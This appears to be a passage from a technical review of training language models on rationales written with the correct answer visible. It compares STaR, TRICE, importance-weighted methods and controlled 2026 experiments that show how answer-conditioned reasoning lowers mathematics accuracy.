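A correct forward attempt is an exact sample from the current model's posterior, so TRICE needs no importance weights. TRICE replaces the hinted rationale as soon as the model solves the problem unaided, which takes $1/p(y\mid x)$ attempts on average, or about 50 in the example above. Meanwhile, training on the stored rationales changes the model and therefore its posterior. If a stored assertion makes the model more likely to write assertions, assertions also become more common among its correct forward attempts. A problem that the model never solves keeps its hinted rationale throughout training, so the bias lasts longest on the problems that rationalisation is meant for.

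TRICE also learns from failed attempts. It subtracts from each update a fraction of the change that would make the new attempt more probable. This makes individual updates less noisy without changing the expected update, because the subtracted term averages to zero. When the new attempt is wrong, the model moves towards the stored rationale and away from the failed one. The fraction grows with the model's success rate, because a failure carries little information when the model fails most of the time.

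Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks. Every version below started from demonstrations that the model generated itself and was scored with greedy decoding.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | GSM8K training problems with a correct rationale | The same for BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
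| STaR | 53.5% | 62.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Four forward attempts per problem, no hint | 77.9% | 64.6% | – | – |
| TRICE, correct rationales only | 72.8% | 67.8% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| TRICE, also using failed attempts | 74.7% | 72.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The full version of TRICE beat STaR by 21.2 points on GSM8K and by 10.8 on BIG-Bench Hard, where it was ahead on 24 of the 27 tasks. TRICE did not use hints on GSM8K, so the gap there is not evidence about how best to use them. The model wrote its first stored rationales without seeing the answer, because starting with hinted ones had led to slower learning and worse results. Phan and colleagues suspect that including the answer in the prompt sometimes encourages untrustworthy explanations. The simplest method in the table did best on GSM8K. It made four forward attempts at each problem and trained on the correct ones, using a lower learning rate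 than TRICE because training became unstable at TRICE's rate.

TRICE used a hint on BIG-Bench Hard, but it also differed from STaR in several other ways. Of the 10.8 points, 5.0 came from learning from failed attempts. STaR also decoded greedily and trained for many steps on the same fixed rationales, whereas TRICE sampled new ones at every step. Most of the 27 tasks had only 150 training questions, and STaR's training loss suggests that the model memorised its rationales on most of them and so would repeat them in the next round. This version of STaR also differed from the original in using prompt tuning, which adjusts a short sequence of input vectors in front of the question and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged.

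STaR's training schedule also differed, allowing about 1,030 steps over ten rounds, compared with 5,000 for TRICE on GSM8K and 500 on BIG-Bench Hard. For GSM8K, the paper does not make clear whether STaR's second attempt had the answer in its prompt. The experiments support sampling fresh rationales and covering hard problems, but they do not isolate the harm from treating $q$ as the posterior.

### What happened when the hinted model was trained

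Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried reweighted wake-sleep, which uses importance weights. It draws several rationales for each problem from a hinted model and weights each by $p(r\mid x)/q(r\mid x,y)$, or by zero if its answer is wrong. It then divides the weights by their sum and trains both the unaided and the hinted model on the weighted rationales. In theory, this moves the hinted model towards the posterior.

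In some runs the rationales shrank until they were empty. A rationale's weight is the product, over all its tokens, of each token's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. Since the tokens come from the hinted model, most of these ratios are slightly below 1. If they were all 0.98, a rationale of 50 tokens would have a weight of 0.36 and one of 200 tokens a weight of 0.018. Rare rationales with very large weights balance this out on average, but a small sample will usually contain none of them. Short rationales then get more weight because they are short, and both models learn to write less.

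Careful tuning sometimes prevented this collapse, but then the hinted model learned to reason just as the unaided model did and paste in the correct answer at the end. In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%, and the task is to find his profit. The hinted model calculated a value of \$120,000 and a loss of \$10,000. It then gave 70,000 as its final answer, which is correct but contradicts the loss it had just calculated.

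Phan and colleagues measured the hint's effect in one run with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over what the hinted model writes, where $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities with and without the hint. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Up to the final-answer section it was 0.61 nats, so the hinted model's reasoning was typically about 1.8 times as probable with the hint as without it. In the answer section it was 42.5 nats, a factor of roughly $3\times10^{18}$. The hint therefore almost completely determined the answer while hardly affecting the reasoning.

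Unlike the bare assertion, this failure includes reasoning, but the reasoning is an ordinary failed attempt with the right number attached. The final-answer check misses both failures. The weights do not reliably prevent this one, because they are divided by their sum. If every sampled rationale ends in a pasted answer, the weights still add up to 1, however tiny they were before the division. The measurement comes from a hinted model that had itself gone through training, so it does not show how often a model that only reads a hint, as in STaR, does the same.

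### Later methods that keep the weights

More recently, Zhou and colleagues have found a way around some of these problems. They first train the hinted model on correct forward attempts, with the answer added to the prompt. This teaches it to write what the unaided model writes when it succeeds, even though it can see the answer. They then sample from the hinted model and train the unaided one on the weighted samples.

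The weight Zhou and colleagues use has two factors. The first is the probability that the unaided model, given the reasoning but not the hint, goes on to the correct answer. If the correct answer was merely pasted on after reasoning that gives Josh a \$10,000 loss, the model will presumably answer −10,000 instead, and the weight will be close to zero. The second factor is the ratio of the reasoning's probability without the hint to its probability with the hint. This ratio varies wildly when the reasoning is thousands of tokens long, so Zhou and colleagues replace the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean, which introduces some bias but is more stable.

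That bias can be large. Suppose the derivation in the earlier example has 200 tokens and the assertion has 10. The geometric means are then 0.99 and 0.40, so the derivation's advantage shrinks from a factor of 1,800 to about 2.5, and the assertions still get about 78% of the total weight. So the method relies on the first stage of training to stop the hinted model from writing many assertions. Zhou and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong baselines with Qwen models on mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

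Other methods apply the correction at a different point. *RAVR* (2025) samples from the hinted model but derives an objective that penalises that model for diverging from the unaided one. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026), a robot-control model sees the correct action and proposes several explanations for it. The method then picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

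### Results in favour of leaving the weights out

Sampling from the hinted model can still work well without weighting the samples. *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same theory, notes that exact sampling from the posterior is infeasible, and uses a hinted prompt instead. Its method shows the model the answer to every problem, including those it could have solved without the hint, and keeps the rationales that pass the final-answer check. On tasks where a model had to predict the scores people gave to chatbot responses and summaries, this method was compared with STaR and with training on correct forward attempts alone. It had the highest accuracy in 37 of 45 combinations of model and criterion, while STaR had the highest in seven and one was a tie. Allowing up to five forward attempts per problem did not eliminate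 the method's advantage.

When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the coherence of summaries, it agreed with the human score 5.1% of the time before training, 5.3% after training on correct forward attempts, 71.3% after STaR and 73.0% after the hinted method. Such low initial agreement suggests the model used the scale differently from the human raters. If so, training only on its correct attempts would mostly repeat the few scores on which they already agreed, whereas hinted rationales bring all the human scores into the training data. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which scores people give, rather than from better reasoning. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on the scores alone would help separate the two.

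The posterior is also a less useful standard when the unaided model can easily be right by luck. Suppose a question has five options, and the model writes a sound derivation 2% of the time and otherwise reasons badly and picks at random. Lucky guesses then make up 19.6% of its attempts, and sound derivations make up only 0.02/0.216, or 9%, of the posterior. The hinted model in the earlier example, with 10% derivations, would do no worse. Lee, Kveton and colleagues also found that their method did better on three multiple-choice tests, but they describe the choice of sampling distribution as specific to the domain and leave mathematics to future work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* that training on answer-conditioned rationales lowered a strong model's accuracy in mathematics.

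## A controlled test of training on reasoning written with the answer in view

The comparisons of training with and without rationalisation also changed other things, such as the number of problems, the training schedule or the learning rate. Lee and colleagues designed an experiment, released in July 2026, to isolate the effect of showing the answer. They had one model write rationales for the same problems with and without the correct answer in its prompt. They then trained a copy of the model on each set of rationales and tested both copies on new problems.

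### One set of problems, two prompts

The generator was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In its thinking mode, it writes a long block of reasoning before a short final response. The block is where the model tries approaches, checks results and abandons dead ends, and here it typically ran to about 20,000 characters. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each mathematics problem, Qwen3-8B wrote two forward attempts and two answer-conditioned rationales, sampling at temperature 0.6. The answer-conditioned prompt added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it.
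2. A program checked the final answers and kept the first correct rationale of each kind.
3. Lee and colleagues kept only the problems for which both prompts had produced a correct rationale, which left 935.
4. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the 935 forward rationales and another on the 935 answer-conditioned ones, with the same settings. As in STaR, each training record paired the rationale with the question alone.

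The two copies are called the forward student and the answer-conditioned student below. Their training was short, with one pass through 935 examples in batches of 48, or about 20 parameter updates.

Any gap between the students therefore comes from training on samples from the hinted distribution instead of the posterior. But in the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was shown answers it did not need, because it had already solved all 935 problems unaided at least once. STaR shows the answer only after the model fails, and Lee and colleagues tested that case separately.

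### Accuracy after each kind of training

Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 95.2% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, the forward student solved 95.1% and the answer-conditioned student 78.9%. The forward student's score ranged from 94.6% to 95.4% and the answer-conditioned student's from 78.0% to 79.6%, so the gap between them is far larger than the variation between runs.

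Lee and colleagues gave the same student models three other mathematics tests. Minerva contains university-level science and mathematics problems, and AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students. The losses in the table were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Test | Forward student | Answer-conditioned student | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the forward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
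| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 | 5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 | 17% |
| Minerva | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 | 21% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 | 38% |

The loss grows with difficulty within MATH-500 too. The students did equally well on the easiest of its five levels, but the answer-conditioned student was 14 to 15 points behind on the next two and about 20 behind on the hardest two. The AIME loss is about 16 problems out of only 60, but it was between 26.7 and 28.3 points in all three runs.

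The effect also appeared in programming, where the "answer" in the prompt was a reference solution and the check was whether the model's own program passed its tests. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 379 pairs of rationales for short Python exercises. On MBPP+, a test of similar exercises, the answer-conditioned student solved 58.8% of the problems and the forward student solved 68.3%. The answer-conditioned student scored lower in each of three runs, by 5.3 to 11.9 points. On a second test, HumanEval+, it scored 9.2 points lower, but that gap was only 1.6 standard errors.

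The answer-conditioned student showed no detectable loss on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it scored 40.2% and the forward student scored 37.6%. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 54.0% and the forward student scored 54.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to tasks where the model has to derive its answer rather than select an option.

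This conclusion is doubtful for GPQA-Diamond, whose questions often need several steps of reasoning. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% in Lee and colleagues' test. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same model scored 58.1% in thinking mode, and training on answer-conditioned reasoning lowered this to 49.5%. If the model gained little from its reasoning in Lee and colleagues' test, damage to that reasoning would hardly have lowered its score.

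### Length and unfinished answers

Answer-conditioned rationales were about 5,800 characters shorter on average than the forward ones, so their length alone could have hurt the student's performance. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each forward rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct final answer, and trained another student, which scored 95.0%. The result was similar in programming, where cutting the forward rationales changed the score from 70.8% to 70.7%.

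Although the answer-conditioned student had trained on shorter rationales, it wrote 29% more than the forward student on MATH-500. It also gave no answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the forward student.

The loss therefore comes from both wrong answers and missing ones. In the first training run, the forward student solved 78 more of the 500 problems than the answer-conditioned student. Among the problems both students finished, only the forward student solved 51 and only the answer-conditioned student solved 7, a net difference of 44. The other 34 come from problems that at least one student did not finish. Slightly more than half of the loss is worse reasoning, and the rest is reasoning that never reaches an answer.

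A tight token limit would exaggerate the second part. Lee and colleagues rescored the outputs as if generation had stopped earlier, and the loss was largest at a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The loss shrank at higher limits but was still between 15.6 and 16.6 points at the full limit.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a related failure in models trained on rationales with a tutor's hints inserted. The more hints the training data contained, the more the models repeated themselves at test time. They also wrote hints to themselves in up to 30.6% of outputs on one test, although no tutor was present. A model trained without hints never did this in 1,440 outputs. Removing the rationales that had the most hints and made no progress from the training data helped the models finish.

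### Where a rationale first states the answer

A model that already knows the answer can state it at once and then argue for it. Lee and colleagues measure this tendency with the answer-first rate. For a set of rationales $C$, it is

$$\mathrm{AFR}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{r\in C}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{pos}(r)<0.2\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{pos}(r)$ is where the correct answer first appears in the thinking block of rationale $r$, measured from 0 at the start of the block to 1 at the end. The bracketed term is 1 if the answer first appears in the first fifth of the block and 0 otherwise.

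The answer-first rate was 26.6% for the forward rationales and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. In many of the answer-conditioned rationales, the answer appeared well before a fifth of the way through the block. It appeared within the first 1,000 characters in 42% of them, compared with 12% of the forward rationales. A forward rationale can also count as answer-first, for instance when the model solves an easy problem quickly and spends the rest of the block checking.

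The answer-conditioned student learned some of this habit. Lee and colleagues computed the rate for the students' own MATH-500 outputs, comparing each output with its own final answer. The rate was 36.5% for the forward student, close to the untrained model's 38.7%, and 48.7% for the answer-conditioned student. The gap was still 9.4 points on the 387 problems that all three models solved, so the answer-conditioned student's mistakes alone do not explain it.

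But the answer-conditioned student wrote longer outputs, so the first fifth of its reasoning covered more text. When Lee and colleagues instead counted answers within a fixed number of characters, the gap on these problems shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. So the evidence that the habit carries over is weaker than the headline rates suggest.

The answer-conditioned student mentioned its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 74% of the time when that answer was wrong, against 45% when it was right. It may have learned to commit to an answer early and defend it, but hard problems may also prompt more early guesses. With 62 wrong answers from a single run, it is difficult to separate these explanations.

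### Changing the instruction while the answer stays visible

The answer-conditioned prompt both shows the answer and asks for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing the instruction. The derive-first instruction tells the model to work the problem out from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. They call the other two instructions, final-check and out-of-band, neutral, and leave their exact wording to the released code. Their names suggest that final-check offers the answer for checking a finished solution and that out-of-band supplies it separately from the task.

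| Instruction given with the answer | MATH-500 accuracy after training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at this answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive-first | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Final-check | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Out-of-band | 94.3% | 0.7 |
| No answer shown (forward attempt) | 95.1% | – |

Most of the harm therefore comes from asking the model to argue towards the answer. The answer-first rate also fell with the derive-first instruction, from 47.4% to 36.0%. A pipeline that has to show the answer could avoid much of this harm by changing one sentence of its prompt, at least with this model and a prompt that reveals only the final answer.

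The two smallest losses are less certain than they look in the table. Lee and colleagues used a memory-saving technique to train the final-check and out-of-band students, but not the forward student. A forward student trained with the technique scored 96.2% in its one run. Against that score, the two losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points. Both are still much smaller than 16.2 points, but having the answer in view may by itself lower the score by more than a point.

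The derive-first result also fits poorly with an experiment by Peng and colleagues, who told their generator to reason step by step and not to reveal the answer until the end. Their student scored 35.0% on AIME, barely above the 33.3% it reached without that instruction and far below the untrained model's 70.0%. Only Lee and colleagues' instruction asks for a fresh derivation, and telling a model to withhold an answer does not give it another way to reach it. However, the wording may not explain the different results, because the training data also differed greatly.

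### Tracing the harm to one line

If the harm comes from stating the answer early, training on rationales that do so should harm a student more than training on the rest. Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth and 497 that stated it later or not at all, and trained a student on each group.

The two groups contain different problems, and the model may answer an easy problem early however it is prompted. So Lee and colleagues also trained two students on the forward rationales for the same two groups. The table gives the results from the first training run.

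| Problems | Forward rationales | Answer-conditioned rationales | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 438 whose answer-conditioned rationale states the answer early | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| The other 497 | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

The choice of problems made almost no difference when the rationales were forward ones, so it cannot explain the gap of 22.0 points between the two answer-conditioned students. Subtracting the gap between the forward students leaves

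$$(86.2-64.2)-(94.8-94.0)=21.2\text{ points}.$$

The average over three training runs was 16.9, with a range from 12 to 21. The difference in rationale length would, if anything, have weakened this result, because the early group had the longer rationales. The student trained on the early group also failed to finish more often, giving no answer on 15.4% of the test problems, compared with 1.6% for the student trained on the late group.

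Lee and colleagues then deleted the line where the correct answer first appeared from each of the 438 early rationales. The typical cut was 302 characters, about 1.4% of the text. Training on the shortened rationales raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%, which closes 83% of the gap to the forward student and is slightly above the late group's 86.2%.

The effect was remarkably large for so small an edit, but there are two reasons for caution about its size. The 64.2% is the lowest score from three runs with the uncut rationales. The other two runs scored 66.0% and 71.8%, which would make the improvement 23 or 17 points instead of 25. Lee and colleagues also do not report deleting a different line of the same length, which would show how much of the change comes from altering the text at all.

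The deleted lines may also have contained more than the answer. Of the forward rationales for the same 438 problems, 48.9% were also answer-first, and the student trained on them scored 94.0%. Stating an answer early is evidently harmless when the model has just worked it out. The damage seems to come from an answer that has no basis in the preceding text, perhaps along with a remark that it is the one to aim for. A line of 300 characters could contain both the answer and such a remark. The answer-first rate counts both kinds of early answer, so it is better suited to comparing prompts on the same problems than to judging a single rationale.

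Even with the line deleted, the student scored 5.2 points lower than its forward counterpart. Training on the late group lowered the score by 8.6 points, although its rationales had no early answer to delete. Some of the harm must therefore come from how the model writes the rest of the reasoning when it already knows the answer.

### Predicting the loss before training

Models differ in how strongly they react to a visible answer. Lee and colleagues measured this with $\Delta\mathrm{AFR}$, the answer-first rate of a model's answer-conditioned rationales minus that of its forward ones. Computing it requires only a sample of rationales and no training. They repeated the main experiment with seven more models, each trained on text it had generated. The accuracies are for MATH-500.

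| Model | $\Delta\mathrm{AFR}$ in points | Untrained | Forward student | Answer-conditioned student | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
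| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The correlation between $\Delta\mathrm{AFR}$ and the loss in accuracy is 0.96. In a straight-line fit to the eight points, each additional point of $\Delta\mathrm{AFR}$ goes with roughly one more point of lost accuracy, so $\Delta\mathrm{AFR}$ can almost be read as a forecast of the loss. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.79 to 0.99, and six of the eight rows come from single training runs.

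Lee and colleagues made four of the forecasts before testing the trained models. Qwen3-1.7B lost 29.8 points (24.4 predicted), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost 8.8 (7.5 predicted), Llama-Nemotron-8B lost 17.6 (17.4 predicted) and GLM-Z1-9B lost 12.2 (10.1 predicted). All four losses were larger than predicted but within the forecasts' margin of about nine points either way, which is wide for losses of this size. When Lee and colleagues retrained Qwen3-1.7B on a set of problems four times as large, its loss fell to 24.8 points, 0.4 above the forecast.

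The analysis left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning. It had a $\Delta\mathrm{AFR}$ of 45.5, the highest of all, and the line predicted a loss of 47.4 points. But both of its students scored below 5% on MATH-500, writing in loops past the token limit and giving a final answer to only 3 and 31 of the 500 problems. Since the forward student did this badly too, the training recipe did not suit this model, and leaving it out is reasonable. However, we still don't know whether the relationship holds for the models that react most strongly to a visible answer.

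Another possible explanation is that stronger models have more accuracy to lose. The untrained model's accuracy correlates with the loss at 0.76. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for it statistically, the correlation between $\Delta\mathrm{AFR}$ and the loss was still 0.91. This adjustment relies on the untrained scores being accurate, and at least one of them is in doubt. Lee and colleagues measured 79.6% on MATH-500 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whereas *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.2%.

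That discrepancy also makes the forward student's apparent ten-point gain over the untrained model harder to interpret. If the untrained model can really solve 92% of the problems, training on forward attempts taught it no new mathematics, and may only have taught it to finish its answers in a form the checking program could read. The comparison between the two students is more reliable, because both went through the same training and the same test.

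In all eight cases the generator and the student were the same model. To test whether the harm depends on this, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rationales from two unrelated models. With Llama-Nemotron-8B as the generator, the student trained on forward rationales scored 94.0% and the one trained on answer-conditioned rationales scored 79.2%. With GLM-Z1-9B, the scores were 93.0% and 82.8%. Forward rationales from a different model lowered Qwen3-8B's score by one or two points, and answer-conditioned ones lowered it by 10 to 15 more. Both kinds of text are off-policy for the student, so an unfamiliar style alone does not explain the harm.

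Transfer to a smaller student was much less consistent. Training Qwen3-1.7B on the rationales from Qwen3-8B led to an average loss of 6.9 points, but one of the three runs gained 0.2 points, while the other two lost 4.0 and 16.8.

### Showing the answer only after a failure

In the experiment closest to STaR, Lee and colleagues used the answer only for problems where forward attempts had failed. They trained one student on the correct forward rationales alone and another on those plus answer-conditioned rationales for the failed problems. The answer-conditioned rationales had to pass the usual check of the final answer.

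| Model | Answer-conditioned share of the combined data | Forward rationales only | Combined data | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 95.2% | 91.2% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 1.5 |

The losses are much smaller than in the main experiment, partly because answer-conditioned rationales made up less of the data. If the harm were proportional to their share, the main results would imply losses of 7.4 and 2.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the failed problems offset some of the harm by adding new material, which is why Zelikman and colleagues included them.

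The 4.0-point loss amounts to 20 of the 500 test problems, or about two and a half standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, but it comes from a single comparison. The 1.5-point loss is an average over two training runs. Both runs showed a loss, but the average is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. So there is fair evidence that STaR's recipe hurt Qwen3-8B and little evidence about the other model.

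This comparison is also less controlled than the main one. For Qwen3-8B, the combined data was about 1.8 times the size of the forward data, so the second student trained for more steps as well as on harder problems. Fine-tuning on difficult material may reduce a strong model's accuracy regardless of who wrote the material or how. The comparison lacks a control student trained on correct forward rationales for the same failed problems. Collecting those rationales takes many more attempts.

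Above all, these models had little to gain. Qwen3-8B already solved 95.2% of MATH-500, so even perfect training data could have added fewer than five points, while bad data could take away much more. GPT-J, the model in the STaR experiments, had far more room to improve. It had no habit of long, careful reasoning to lose, and even a mediocre rationale could be better than what it wrote unaided. The 2022 and 2026 results are therefore compatible, and the outcome probably depends on how well the model already reasons about the kind of problem in the data.

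### Similar experiments by other groups

Kim and colleagues had found similar harm four months earlier. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct responses, which it had written either unaided or with a full solution in the prompt.

| Test | Untrained | After unaided responses | After responses written with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |
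| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |

The loss on MATH-500, 25.4 points, is more than three times the 7.3 that Lee and colleagues found for the same model. The hint was also far more informative, since it included the complete reasoning of an earlier solution and not just the final answer. The model mostly condensed what it had been shown. Its responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the unaided ones. Kim and colleagues did not match the two sets for length, so some of the loss may come from training on very short examples.

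Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the model stops expressing doubt. They counted ten words that often signal uncertainty in reasoning, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". On 100 problems that were difficult for the model, an unaided response contained 182.5 of these words on average, and a response written with the full solution in view contained 8.8. A student model trained on the second kind of response gets almost no examples of noticing a mistake and changing course. This fits Lee and colleagues' data, which show early commitment to wrong answers, and the two explanations may describe the same change in the text.

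The experiments disagree on whether the instruction matters most. Kim and colleagues gave the model the solution and told it to solve the original question correctly, without asking it to justify anything, and the resulting data was still very harmful. A neutral instruction evidently offers little protection when the prompt contains a whole solution that the model can condense. Lee and colleagues' finding that merely showing the answer lowers the score by about a point should therefore be applied only to prompts that show a bare final answer.

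Peng and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with general requests instead of mathematics. They took 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, along with good responses, and had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model write reasoning that led to each response. After training on this data, Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, and Qwen3-32B fell from 73.3% to 56.7%.

These falls are not strong confirmation, because there was no matching student trained on forward reasoning, and Peng and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the lack of competition mathematics in the data. They compared the two kinds of reasoning on a subset of 16,000 prompts, using ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests graded by another model. Forward reasoning scored 45.2 and answer-conditioned reasoning 44.0 with one generator, and 37.8 and 35.4 with another. Showing the response therefore lowered scores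 by only 1.2 and 2.4 points on tasks with no single correct answer.

The clearest contrary result concerns questions that a model often gets wrong. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied passages. Their baselines included a version of STaR's rationalisation, and they tested every trained model on two similar datasets not used in training, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA.

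| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Correct forward rationales | 42.6% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| STaR-style rationalisation | 51.0% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Answers without rationales | 56.2% | 47.9% | 49.7% |

Rationalisation beat forward rationales by 8.4 points on MuSiQue and by 7 to 9 points on the other two datasets. Qwen3-8B, which lost accuracy in mathematics, gained here, where it started at 34.2% and had failed many of the training questions. The prompt also contains the passages, so a rationale can support a known answer by pointing to the right facts, and the student can do the same at test time. A mathematics problem, by contrast, does not contain the steps that lead to its answer.

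Li and colleagues compared whole training recipes, so rationalisation's advantage over forward rationales includes the effect of covering more questions. Not all of the improvement on MuSiQue came from reasoning, since training on the answers alone did better there, probably in part by teaching the model what form of answer the dataset expects. On the other two datasets, the model trained on answers alone scored below the untrained model, while the one trained with rationalisation scored well above it. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long texts, rationalisation lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 58.7%, while training on forward rationales gave 62.7%.

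## More attempts or the answer: which failed problems to rationalise

When a forward attempt fails, a trainer can sample more attempts, show the model the answer, or drop the problem. STaR shows the answer after a single failure. Several of its successors sample again and drop the problems the model still cannot solve. The right choice depends on how often the model solves the problem unaided, how easily it can be right by luck, and how many attempts the trainer has the compute to sample.

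### The cost of waiting for a correct attempt

If each forward attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct rationale in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the first one takes $1/p$ attempts on average. At a success rate of 2%, 32 attempts give

$$1-0.98^{32}\approx 0.48.$$

At that rate, a trainer who wants to be 95% sure of finding a correct rationale needs 149 attempts.

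| Success rate | Average wait | Found within 8 attempts | Within 32 | Within 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99.6% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 10% | 10 | 57% | 97% | ~100% |
| 2% | 50 | 15% | 48% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 500 | 2% | 6% | 23% |

If a hinted attempt passes the final-answer check with probability $s$, it takes $1/s$ generations on average to get one that passes. That is about one generation if the model can nearly always reach an answer it has seen, so on a problem it solves 2% of the time without the hint, the hint reduces the number of generations by a factor of about 50. But $s$ can be small. For GPT-J, it was about 0.4 on CommonsenseQA and below 0.01 on GSM8K.

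The trainer also has to estimate $p$, and one failure provides little information about it. A model can fail a problem under greedy decoding that it would solve in 40% of sampled attempts. Even eight sampled failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem, since it would fail all eight attempts about 6% of the time on a problem with a 30% success rate. STaR therefore probably gives the model the answer to many problems it would have solved with a few more attempts.

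### STaR's case against resampling

Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing more samples at a higher temperature, but temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently produced worse models than the loop without rationalisation. GPT-J reached more correct answers through bad reasoning, and training on that reasoning hurt its performance on new problems. The effect was clearest in addition, where the scratchpads gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. They also objected that ten samples take about ten times as long to generate as one. They give no accuracy figures for the higher-temperature runs.

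A little arithmetic shows where the bad reasoning could come from. Suppose an attempt is correct and sound with probability $g$, and correct but unsound with probability $b$. The share of false positives among the kept rationales is then

$$\frac{b}{g+b}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so sampling one problem more often does not make its kept rationales worse on average. The share can still rise across the training set, because extra attempts add harder problems, where $g$ is small. A higher temperature can also reduce $g$ more than $b$, since a long derivation has many steps that a stray token can make wrong and a lucky guess has few. STaR's alternative combined more samples with a higher temperature, so its result does not show which of the two caused the harm.

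### ReST-EM's case against showing the answer

*Beyond Human Data*, from a Google DeepMind team, instead uses repeated sampling without rationalisation. Its method, ReST-EM, samples at temperature 0.7, one of the settings that had failed with GPT-J. The team dropped rationalisation because, in preliminary experiments, it led to a "substantial increase in false positive solutions". The paper gives no figures for this increase, and does not explain how the team judged the reasoning or report whether the false positives lowered accuracy after training.

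The rest of the paper shows that the loop can work well without hints. About 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, had at least one correct solution, so the method dropped roughly a third. Losing them may have made little difference, since training on only 1,000 problems gave a significant gain. To stop easy problems from dominating, the team kept at most ten solutions to each.

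They also tested whether it is better to sample many solutions at once or over several rounds. Drawing three times as many solutions in a single round gave 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The differences are small, but they suggest that it is better to retrain the model before going back to the problems it failed.

### Why the two disagree

Both teams rejected the alternative because of false positives, but neither published a measurement of them. Both findings can be true because the models, tasks and budgets were so different.

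GPT-J solved 3.1% of GSM8K from a prompt. The largest PaLM 2 model in *Beyond Human Data* solved 44.0% of MATH, a much harder set, when the team took the most common answer among 64 samples. A stronger model has a larger $g$, and probably loses less accuracy at a higher temperature because it assigns more probability to each correct step. This explanation is an inference, as neither team varied only the model's strength.

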